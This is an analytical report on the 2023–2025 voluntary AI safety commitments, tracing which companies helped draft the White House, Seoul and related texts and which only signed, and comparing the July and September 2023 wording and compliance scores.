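# Which companies wrote the international AI commitments of 2023–2025, and which only signed them

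## The texts, the companies and how to tell an author from a follower

On 21 July 2023 seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced eight promises at the White House about testing, securing and labelling their AI systems. This was the first of a series of voluntary texts on advanced AI that governments and companies agreed between 2023 and 2025. Eight other companies signed a revised version that September. In February 2025 the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai and the US companies Nvidia and Magic signed a separate set of commitments, which Britain and South Korea had published nine months earlier and which built partly on the White House text.

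Governments list companies the same way whether or not they helped write the text, and any company listed is a *signatory*. Some signatories were also *rule-makers*, meaning they saw the text while its wording was still open and had a traceable chance to change it. Others were *rule-takers*, who saw the text only after others had settled the wording. The difference matters because complying with the same sentence can take one company no effort and another a great deal. It matters more if the rule-makers were mostly *incumbents*, companies already among the leading AI developers when officials drafted the text.

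### Promises in place of laws

A *voluntary commitment* is a published promise by a company to a government or the public, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments had little else ready in 2023. On the September day when the eight additional companies signed, the Senate was about to hold a closed-door forum with AI executives and White House staff were still working on an executive order, according to Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023). The July commitments were openly a stopgap. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional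 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, welcomed the step on the condition that binding regulation followed, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Voluntary measures had attractions besides speed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and follow one approach across countries with different laws. They give a longer list of drawbacks: a company may stay out, sign and do nothing, do only part of the work, or do it in a way outsiders cannot check. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring its commitments. When Wang and her co-authors scored the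 signatories on public evidence, the average was 53%.

In the United States, voluntary commitments were meant to fill in until legislation was ready, but Washington now prefers them to law. President Biden issued his executive order and his successor rescinded it, but nobody revoked the companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the signatories accept it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. The accord has no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

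Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a respectable case for governing this way in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argue that AI changes too quickly for any central body, and that a loose network of codes, standards and laws adapts better. They add that governments cannot judge advanced models without close and continuous help from industry, and that up to the end of 2024 only a few countries and large technology companies could afford to build such models. This made for an awkward position, because the companies best able to advise on the rules were also the ones the rules were about.

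### Six texts

Five texts from 2023 to 2025 make up the series. The New Delhi commitments came later and serve as a comparison.

| Date | Text | Host | Company signatories | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | United States | 7 | Voluntary, until regulation covers the same issues |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, revised | United States | 8 more; Apple's signature in July 2024 made 16 in all | Voluntary, on the same terms |
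| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7, under Japan's presidency | None as such; 19 companies reported under it in the first round | Voluntary |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | United Kingdom and South Korea | 16; 20 from February 2025 | Voluntary |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | See the section on the EU code | Voluntary, beside a binding law |
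| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | India | At least 11 | Voluntary |

The counts measure different things. Governments issued the G7 code for companies to adopt voluntarily, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, later built a reporting system around it. The figure of 19 comes from *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and refers to the first reports, which appeared in April 2025. For Seoul, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original sixteen companies, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the four that joined later. The New Delhi figure is a minimum because both sources give partial lists. *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), from the consultancy The Asia Group, names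 eleven companies after the word "including", and the list in The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) ends with "among others".

Unlike the other texts, the EU code accompanies a binding law, the EU AI Act. The code is for *general-purpose AI providers*, the Act's term for companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. These providers must comply with the Act even if they choose not to sign the code.

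The White House text may look out of place in a list of international agreements, since one government announced it with seven companies from its own country. But the administration had already discussed the commitments with twenty other governments. The July fact sheet, which survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has the full list, with India, Japan, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom on it and China absent. In the July text itself the administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Ten months later the British government named the US commitments, together with the G7 code, among the agreements on which the Seoul text built. So the wording that seven American companies accepted in July 2023 had a foreign career ahead of it, and its drafters meant it to. (Consulting a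 government is of course not the same as consulting its companies. The UAE was on the list of twenty, yet no Emirati company signed any of these texts before Seoul.)

### Models, weights and five kinds of company

*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. ChatGPT's weights stay on computers that OpenAI controls, so someone who asks it how to mend a bicycle receives only the answer. Meta lets people download Llama 3's weights as files. They can then run the model at home, train it further on repair manuals or remove its tendency to refuse certain requests, and Meta cannot take the files back.

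A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model about as capable as, or more capable than, the best then available, so the models that qualify change from year to year. Each text also sets its own threshold. The model-specific promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at the most advanced model that the signing company itself has produced.

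The signatories are in different businesses, and five kinds cover nearly all of them:

- Closed-model developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic are the plainest cases.
- Open-weight developers publish their weights for others to download. Meta's Nick Clegg pointed to Llama 3 when his company signed at Seoul, and the head of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute declared a commitment to open-sourcing its language models.
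- Cloud and chip suppliers rent out or sell the computing power that AI needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the large clouds, and Nvidia designs the chips.
- Business-software vendors such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir build AI into products for other companies, often using models that someone else trained.
- Startups, such as Inflection, Cohere, Magic and MiniMax, are young companies with fewer staff to spare for compliance and for trips to Washington or Seoul.

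The five kinds of company overlap a good deal. Google develops closed models and has a cloud business. Cohere is a startup that sells to businesses, and its research arm released open-weight models at the New Delhi summit. Anthropic and OpenAI were young companies in 2023 but already incumbents. Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, fits none of the five kinds.

Sorting authors from followers is still useful, because the promises in the texts are mostly the same for every company. Guarding unreleased model weights is a serious and expensive duty for OpenAI. It requires almost nothing of a software vendor that trains few models, and for a company that plans to publish its weights, it lasts only until release day. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House text for this and recommend commitments tailored to a company's place in the supply chain. It is harder to prove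 whether such mismatches raised rivals' costs.

Four of the incumbents, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also founded the *Frontier Model Forum*, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. They announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event. EDRM's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023), a commentary for lawyers, gives this date but wrongly puts the number of founders at five. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024. The chief executives of the four founding companies had met the President and Vice President in May 2023, two months before the commitments were announced.

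One of the July promises was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for sharing safety standards, and the Forum fits that clause closely. Its founders may already have had it in mind when they agreed to the wording, or they may have set it up because the White House had asked for something of the kind. The dates of the promise and the Forum's founding are consistent with either explanation.

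Scores for later conduct do not establish which companies wrote the text either. Wang and colleagues ranked the six members of the Forum in the top six places, as one would expect if the text described what those companies were already doing. But the scoring relied on what companies had published about themselves, and large AI developers publish more.

### Five degrees of participation

A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company influenced a text. A company can be related to a text in five ways, and each requires a different kind of proof.

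1. Nobody approached the company. Its absence from the list cannot establish this, because it may have refused. Apple was missing in 2023 and signed in July 2024, and the dates alone leave open whether the White House had asked it the first time. An invitation list would settle the point, as would a plain statement from the host or the company.
2. Officials consulted it, meaning that they asked for its views, perhaps without showing it any wording. Minutes, published submissions or the host's own account can establish this. The White House disclosed the May 2023 meeting with the four chief executives, and also a second meeting, on cybersecurity, that it held at the companies' request. That is good evidence of access. It is not evidence that anyone discussed a draft.
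3. Officials showed it drafts. Proof would be a dated draft with a record of who received it, or a participant's account. It also has to concern the right document. The OECD designed its reporting system for the G7 code with experts from business, among others, and piloted it in mid-2024, according to OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Those experts had a hand in the reporting form. The G7 had finished the code the year before.
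4. The company was able to obtain changes. This takes the most evidence: the earlier wording, a request from the company, the later wording, and ideally an official who confirms that the one led to the other.
5. The host asked it to sign a finished text. Here dates usually suffice. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a publication date of 21 May 2024 and a single logged update, on 7 February 2025, which added organisations. The four companies that joined that day were rule-takers.

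A company was a rule-maker if it could get the text changed. Being consulted, or seeing a draft without a chance to respond, was not enough. Many companies may fall between the rule-makers and those that only signed.

Participants' own accounts help but can be self-serving, since a company may want credit for a text and a government may want to look as though it drove a bargain. Near the top of the official announcement from Seoul, Britain and South Korea "have secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies", which suggests that the companies agreed to something. Further down, South Korea's minister Lee Jong-ho welcomes commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments, which suggests that the companies helped to make them. Neither passage shows which of the sixteen did any drafting.

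Comparing two versions of a text can show that a clause changed, but not who asked for the change. Under the July 2023 wording, a company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could sign and have no duties under the model-specific promises until it overtook the whole industry. Under the September wording, those promises applied to its next model that beat its own previous best. White House officials seem the most likely source of the change, since it gave the eight new signatories real duties. But one of the eight could have proposed it to have something credible to show customers, or one of the original seven could have pressed for it so that competitors had the same duties. Identifying who was responsible would take a dated request or a witness who was there.

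## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the seven companies that agreed them

The White House seems to have had the idea for the July commitments, and the companies then helped to work out the content. The evidence shows little more than that. Nobody has published a draft, a list of who received one, or a company's request for a change. The available sources are press calls, interviews and corporate statements, which contain much more detail about who attended which meeting than about who wrote which sentence.

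### From April to July

In late April 2023, shortly before Vice President Harris's meeting, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies at the industry's invitation during a security conference in San Francisco. FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting* reports that she asked them to consider watermarking what their models produce (adding a signal that identifies it as machine-made), being more open about training data and sharing good practice with each other. The July commitments included watermarking and sharing good practice but not openness about training data, although Neuberger later said that Harris had also raised that with the companies.

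On the evening of 3 May, an official told reporters that Harris would meet the heads of "four companies at the forefront of AI innovation" the next day. In the transcript from the White House (2023), the official says they would discuss risks and how the companies would fulfil the pledges they had already made in public, but she does not mention a draft. Biden's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, as well as the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

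Two officials have since said that the meeting was about commitments. About a month afterwards, Neuberger said in CyberScoop's *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats* that the White House had brought the companies in to discuss "a set of voluntary controls" that the administration believed would reduce the risks. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024) that the President and Vice President called in the chief executives to talk about the need for voluntary commitments. He said "we then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies came back in July. Neuberger's account is the better evidence because she gave it before there was any success to take credit for. In both accounts the government approached the companies first, but neither official said whether any wording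 existed in May.

The record of the next few weeks is less clear. Neuberger said the White House gave key firms classified briefings on cybersecurity and then held detailed talks with them on insider threats. According to an Associated Press report that PBS carried, by 20 June senior officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI, Zients's office was preparing federal actions, and the administration wanted commitments from companies. No public source identifies the person or office that wrote the first version of the commitments.

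The companies also credited the White House with leading the process. Nick Clegg of Meta welcomed a "White House-led process", as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported, and OpenAI described the White House as the coordinator. The day before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *AI Leaders Set to Accede to White House Demand for Safeguards* (2023) reported that the companies would act at the White House's request. This account suited both sides, because it made the administration look firm and the public gives more weight to promises a government has extracted than to those a company has written for itself.

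Other descriptions sound more like a negotiation. In Technology Record's *Microsoft to support the White House on the future of AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised President Biden for bringing the industry together "to hammer out concrete steps". In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, called the framework "pre-negotiated" with the companies, though the events he described predated the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributed the result to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying" without specifying who had lobbied whom.

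The dates give limited evidence about the drafting. Microsoft (2023) dated its own additional commitments 19 July, so it knew roughly what was in the White House commitments at least two days before they were announced. The July text also mentions Claude 2, which Anthropic released on 11 July. Either someone was still editing the text in the last ten days before the announcement, or the drafters knew the model's name before the public did.

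The four companies from the May meeting are therefore probably rule-makers. Officials consulted them and, according to Buchanan, worked with them on the content, which would have been hard to do without showing them draft text. But no particular phrase can be traced to any of the four. The evidence that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were rule-makers is weaker. They sent executives to the ceremony and signed, but no public account records when they first saw the text.

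Better evidence of who wrote a text sometimes becomes public. In 2026 a different administration prepared a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Data Privacy + Security Insider relayed reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three had jointly submitted edits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration had decided not to publish the finished framework. The 2023 commitments were published, but very little is public about how they were written.

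### How four companies became seven

The White House never published criteria for choosing the seven. It came closest in May, when reporters asked why Mark Zuckerberg was missing. An official said the White House had wanted "companies currently leading in the space", above all those with consumer products (Fortune 2023, citing CNN).

By July, officials had either changed that test or reached a different result with it. According to Kantrowitz, in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Coming for Sam Altman and OpenAI*, Meta spent the intervening weeks releasing products that competed with OpenAI's, including the language model Llama 2. Officials may have decided that Meta was now a leader. They may also have seen that a safety agreement would be obviously incomplete without the best-known publisher of model weights. Amazon was hardly a consumer AI company, but the July text lists its Titan model among those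 at the industry frontier. Inflection's inclusion is the hardest to explain. It was a startup that resembled the other six mainly in the reputation of its founders, one of whom, Mustafa Suleyman, had also co-founded DeepMind.

The White House knew of other companies it could have included. In May it announced that several companies would submit their models to public testing at DEF CON, a hacker convention. SecurityWeek reported that they included Nvidia, Hugging Face and Stability AI, as well as the four from the Harris meeting. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, and Stability AI had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Both companies' businesses depended on open release, and neither was among the seven in July.

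Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, noted that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were also missing. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, the linguist Emily Bender guessed that Nvidia and IBM stayed away because they were less enthusiastic about talk of superhuman AI. No public source shows whether the White House approached any of these companies in July or whether any declined.

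### The eight promises

The companies committed to:

1. Carry out *red-teaming*, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail, with both their own staff and outsiders. The areas include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias and a model's capacity to copy itself.
2. Share information on risks with each other and with governments, through a forum or similar body.
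3. Protect unreleased model weights against theft and leaks.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Give users a way to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

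Few of these commitments conflicted with the companies' plans. Experts said the companies' practices already reflected the promises, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. The same report called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator". Bloomberg Government found that the package formalised and expanded existing measures, but noted that companies only had to report risks such as bias, not remove them. A White House official told reporters that some promises would change what the companies did, but the coverage included no examples from the official.

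Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* noted that the commitments lacked action on training data, payment for copyrighted work and jobs. White House officials had asked for openness about training data at least twice that spring, but they got less than they had asked for. They may have met resistance from companies that were facing questions about copyright, or they may have dropped the point themselves to get a deal by the summer.

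### Weights, and the missing rule on release

The third commitment, whose heading covers "proprietary and unreleased" model weights, relates most directly to how the companies make money. Each company promises to treat the unreleased weights of its most powerful new models as core intellectual property. To reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", it also promises to give access only to staff who need it for their work, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment.

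All seven companies could sign the clause because of the words "unreleased" and "unsanctioned". The first excludes published weights from the duty, and the second limits the danger to releases the company did not approve. Meta could therefore publish a model without breaking its commitment, while for OpenAI and Anthropic the clause described what they already intended to do.

The required level of protection also varies by company. Each company agreed to insider-threat detection consistent with what it provides for its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so one with weak security everywhere could satisfy that part of the commitment with equally weak detection. The New York Times made the related point that these companies would want to protect their intellectual property anyway.

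On the same day, the White House issued a fact sheet that went further. In the copy held by AGORA, the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Having to consider security risks would be a light duty on a company about to publish its weights. The third commitment itself includes no such duty, and its security measures apply only to unreleased weights.

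Within days, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research group GovAI, that the text gave no details on how a company should decide whether to publish its model weights. They considered this one of the most notable omissions. They noted that Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were reluctant to do so and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. They were not surprised that the announcement contained no consensus. They quote "only when intended" as part of the commitment, but those words come from the fact sheet.

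This explanation is plausible, because the seven companies disagreed publicly about publishing weights. A rule against it would have gone against Meta's strategy in the same week that Meta released Llama 2, while praise for it would have embarrassed the companies that were warning about it. Wording that applies only until release avoids both problems, and it reads very much like a compromise that the companies' lawyers could accept.

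Two other explanations, however, don't require a disagreement between the companies. One comes from Ee and O'Brien's own post, where they point out that the commitments also fail to specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to deploy a model at all. That gap applies to closed models as well as open ones, and there was no split between Meta and the rest over closed models to hide. Perhaps none of the seven wanted to give up control over what it launched and when, or perhaps officials never asked them to.

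The other explanation is that the clause was about espionage from the start. Neuberger's talks with the companies that spring dealt with cybersecurity and insider threats, and Ee and O'Brien cite senior officials who feared that China or other adversaries would steal leading models. Officials worried about theft would write about weights that a company wants to keep secret, and would have had no particular reason to settle the argument over open release in the same paragraph.

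An early draft would help a great deal in deciding between these explanations. If the word "unreleased" was there before Meta joined, the clause was probably not a concession to Meta. If it was added afterwards, Ee and O'Brien's explanation would look much stronger. The disagreement they describe is real and probably made a rule on release harder to agree, but nobody has shown that the seven companies ever discussed such a rule.

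### Audio and images, but not text

In April Neuberger had asked the companies to consider watermarking the content they generate, apparently without limiting the request to any medium. The fifth commitment covers only audio and visual content. Here too the fact sheet was broader than the commitment, since it promised that users would know "when content is AI generated", and Axios wrongly reported that the pledge included text.

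There is a good technical reason for the narrower wording. A signal is easier to hide in a picture's millions of pixels than in a paragraph, which has few places to put one and can lose it when reworded. Ee and O'Brien mention technical barriers but could not tell whether those or political ones explained the omission. Neuberger had said in the CyberScoop interview that the technology varied between text, video and images, but was mature enough to make a mark "somewhat difficult to remove".

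Whatever the reason, leaving text out of the watermarking clause was convenient for the companies. Written answers were the main product of the chatbots that had started the excitement about AI, and Anthropic, which sold little else, had almost nothing to mark. The clause also applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, so the company has considerable control over when the duty begins. It exempts the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily tell from reality.

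The commitment refers to "publicly available systems" without distinguishing between models that a company runs itself and open-weight models that anyone can download. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can mark every picture before the customer receives it. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model with the marking switched off, and the developer may never find out. Stability AI would have had good reason to ask for this distinction if it had taken part in the negotiations.

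### Twenty governments and no foreign companies

Before the announcement, the administration consulted twenty governments: the UK, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in Europe; Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile in the Americas; Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the Philippines in Asia; Israel and the UAE in the Middle East; Kenya and Nigeria in Africa; and Australia and New Zealand. The fact sheet does not indicate what these governments saw or whether any of them obtained a change, but it connects the commitments to the code of conduct that the G7 was then preparing. Microsoft's Smith said he hoped the commitments would contribute to the discussion of an international code.

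The range of companies was much narrower than the range of governments, and all seven signatories were American. Canada was on the list of governments, but Toronto's Cohere was not among the signatories. Neither was London's Stability AI, nor the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had published the weights of its Falcon models that spring. A foreign developer's best chance of being heard was through its government, and there is no sign that any government made the case for one.

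American groups outside the industry had some access. Biden met researchers and campaigners in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. But Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* that business leaders should be included, "but they should not be leading the conversation". Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write the test that others would grade them on.

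Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, complained in the same NPR report carried by Michigan Public that big established firms can "kind of game it to benefit them" and that "the newcomers don't have a say". He was right that newcomers had no visible say, with the partial exception of Inflection, which was itself a newcomer. The advantage to the big firms is less obvious. Small companies had no duties unless they signed, and even then they had few, because the July text set a high threshold. Any harm to them would have had to come later, if customers began to expect a signature or legislators copied the text into law.

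The second possibility was plausible. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. In 2026 OpenAI still listed them among the building blocks of a federal safety framework.

The day before the announcement, a White House official told reporters that other companies might choose to join the commitments, "and we welcome them choosing". The offer was genuine, and more companies joined in September. But it did not meet Menaldo's objection that newcomers could not influence the rules, because it only invited them to sign rules that the first seven companies had already accepted.

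Inflection's Suleyman wanted signing to be required, not just invited. At the start of September, six weeks after his company signed, he told the Financial Times that Nvidia's chips were a chokepoint and that the United States should require anyone who uses them to sign up to "at least the voluntary commitments", Fortune (2023) reported.

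## How the White House text changed when eight more companies signed

On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed the White House commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Cohere and Stability AI were the first signatories based outside the United States. Their text differed from the one the first seven companies had accepted in July in which models the promises covered and how much a company had to do for each one.

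The White House (2023) announced a "second round" of commitments and mentioned no change in wording. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, described the new commitments as "mirroring" those of July, and FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* treated the two sets as the same. But the announcement had a separate document for the September commitments. In the copy on Longterm Wiki, the words "second round of voluntary commitments" link to a file named for September 2023.

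### The two documents side by side

| Part of the text | July 2023 | September 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | One page on companies' duties and the need for new laws | None | Little, since the September fact sheet covers similar ground |
| Subject | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" | Narrower |
| Roles | Nothing | Different actors have different responsibilities, and risk management depends on each system's capabilities | Looser |
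| Scope | Models more powerful than the industry's best, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 | Models more powerful than the signing company's own best | Wider for companies behind the frontier |
| 1. Red-teaming | Significant attention to five areas of risk | The same, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", plus a phrase on privacy laws, regulations and contracts | Looser |
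| 2. Information sharing | A forum "can facilitate" sharing | The same, but consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts | Slightly looser |
| 3–8. Weights, bounties, watermarks, public reports, research, social benefits | – | Identical wording | Changed only through the scope clause |

The most important change is the new one-sentence scope clause. It changed five of the eight commitments, because red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who find flaws, watermarking and public reporting all apply only to models or systems in scope. Ee and O'Brien had called the July announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, but the September clause dropped that target.

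The edited text still used the word "frontier" elsewhere, so all eight new signatories promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" for society's benefit. They included Palantir, which does not develop frontier models as far as Wang and colleagues know. The leftover wording looks like the result of lightly editing someone else's text.

The phrase about privacy and contracts is also oddly placed. In the red-teaming commitment, it qualifies what companies "understand", which is a belief. In the information-sharing commitment, it qualifies what a forum "can" do, which was never a firm duty. A company can still cite the phrase when it declines to share a finding or open a system to outside testers. Contracts are a better excuse than privacy laws because a company helps write its own contracts.

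### A model better than the last one but weaker than GPT-4

Suppose that GPT-4 scores 100 on some agreed measure of overall power, that a September signatory's best model scores 60, and that its next model will score 75. (Neither document names such a measure.)

The July clause does not cover the new model, because 75 is below 100. The company could release it without red-teaming, a bounty or a safety report and without breaking its promises. The September clause does cover the model, because 75 is above 60, so all five model-specific promises apply.

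But the September text also lets the company do less under one of those promises. If the new model summarises insurance claims, the company can decide that chemical weapons and self-replication are not relevant to its "capabilities and use case" and leave them out of its tests. The July text has no such exception. If the new model had scored 110, both clauses would have covered it, and the July text would have required the company to give significant attention to every area of risk on the list.

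The edits gave more duties to companies behind the frontier and relaxed the testing duty for any company that reached the frontier. For the eight companies that signed in September, the first effect was probably much larger, because even a qualified duty to test required more of them than no duty.

A company that has never built a generative model has no "most advanced model" to beat, so the clause might cover its first model automatically or might cover nothing. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, a later model scoring 70 is in scope. If the bar rises with each new model, the cheaper model scoring 70 is exempt once the company has one scoring 75.

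The September clause could also exclude some models that the July clause covers. The July clause compares a new model with *released* models, while the September clause compares it with the best model the company has *produced*, which could be unreleased. A company with a stronger unreleased model could therefore launch the best product on the market without the September clause applying to it. This would have been a serious loophole for OpenAI, but it hardly mattered for Salesforce.

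### Which edits suited which companies

The sentence on roles suits companies whose main business isn't training large models. Palantir builds software around models, Scale AI prepares data and tests other developers' models, and Nvidia's main business is chips. Because the text refers to "different responsibilities", each of them can argue that a given promise applies mainly to other companies.

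The words "use case" suit Adobe and Stability AI, because an image generator is unlikely to produce instructions for making a nerve agent. They also suit Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, which sell models for office work.

The phrase on privacy and contracts suits companies that handle customers' data, including IBM, Salesforce and Palantir. It may suit Scale AI best. Scale AI red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI, and a company doing such work could hardly tell an industry forum about weaknesses in a client's model without the client's permission.

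None of this is evidence that a company asked for the changes. The same phrase would have been just as useful to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud businesses also depend on contracts, and a cautious government lawyer could have added it without hearing from any company. The scope clause is even harder to explain as a favour to the eight companies, because it added to their duties.

The watermarking clause still made no distinction between systems that a company runs itself and models that people download, though Stability AI had good reason to want one. The September fact sheet also kept July's line about considering security risks before releasing weights. Stability AI either didn't ask for changes on these points or asked and didn't get them. Wang and colleagues later credited it for attaching labels to images through its own online service, the part a publisher of weights can control.

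The public statements give little evidence of whether the eight companies helped write the text. The fact sheet lists the same twenty governments as in July among those the administration consulted, but does not mention asking the companies about wording. FedScoop reported that Akash Jain, president of Palantir's US government business, praised "open discussions between industry and policymakers like today". He was referring to the 12 September meeting with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials, which took place after the text was finished.

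The eight companies accepted commitments 3 to 8 as written, since the wording had been public since July and did not change. Their role in the edited passages is unknown. The wording was evidently open to change at some point that summer, so one or more of the eight could have influenced it, but no public evidence shows that any of them asked for an edit or saw a draft.

### Apple's signature and the position of the first seven

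On 26 July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments", but did not specify which version. Press accounts differ on the date of the commitments. Crouse (2024) gave September 2023 in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety*, while Tom's Guide gave July 2023 in *Apple signs AI safety pact alongside OpenAI and Meta*. Ben Buchanan told Tech Brew (2024) that the signature was "a natural outgrowth" of Apple's launch of AI products that June, which explains the timing but not which version Apple signed.

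Apple more likely signed the September version, which was more recent and which the administration had already used for companies that joined late. That version would also have covered Apple's next improved model, whether or not it beat the best in the industry. But no public document confirms that Apple signed it.

There is no sign that the first seven companies adopted the new wording. The September announcement attributes its commitments to "these eight leading AI companies". A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, records two adoptions, in July and September, and no later event. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which could suggest that it amended a single text for all the companies, but they offer no evidence that the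 first seven agreed to the change.

The companies' own pages help little here. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported, citing the Midas Project, that Anthropic had taken the 2023 commitments off its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic's updated account of its safety practices, published in July 2026, matched those practices to the G7, Seoul and New Delhi texts, among others, but not to the 2023 commitments.

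If the first seven companies did stay on the July wording, two scope clauses have applied side by side since September 2023. If Meta, one of the first seven, and Cohere, which signed later, each released a model that beat their own previous best but not GPT-4, Cohere's promises to red-team the model and publish a report on it would apply, but Meta's would not. Meta can do more than it promised, and it did publish safety tests for Llama 3.3. The later signatories therefore had looser duties for each model, but those duties covered more models.

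### What the sixteen companies did afterwards

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the signatories' published conduct matched the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the White House text, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. A company scored zero on an indicator if its documents were too vague or the search found nothing.

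The seven July signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight September signatories averaged 44.6%. Apple scored 13.3%, though it had signed only five months earlier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The July group in this sample consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored only 36.7%, so comparing early signers with later ones is nearly the same as comparing Forum members with non-members. Part of the gap between members and non-members also comes from the scoring, because members received two of the 30 points for sharing information through the Forum. Without those two indicators, the gap falls from about 34 percentage points to just over 30.

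Grouping the individual scores by commitment shows where the July and September signatories differed most:

| Commitment | July group | September group |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 38% |
| Protection of weights | 38% | 13% |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 97% |
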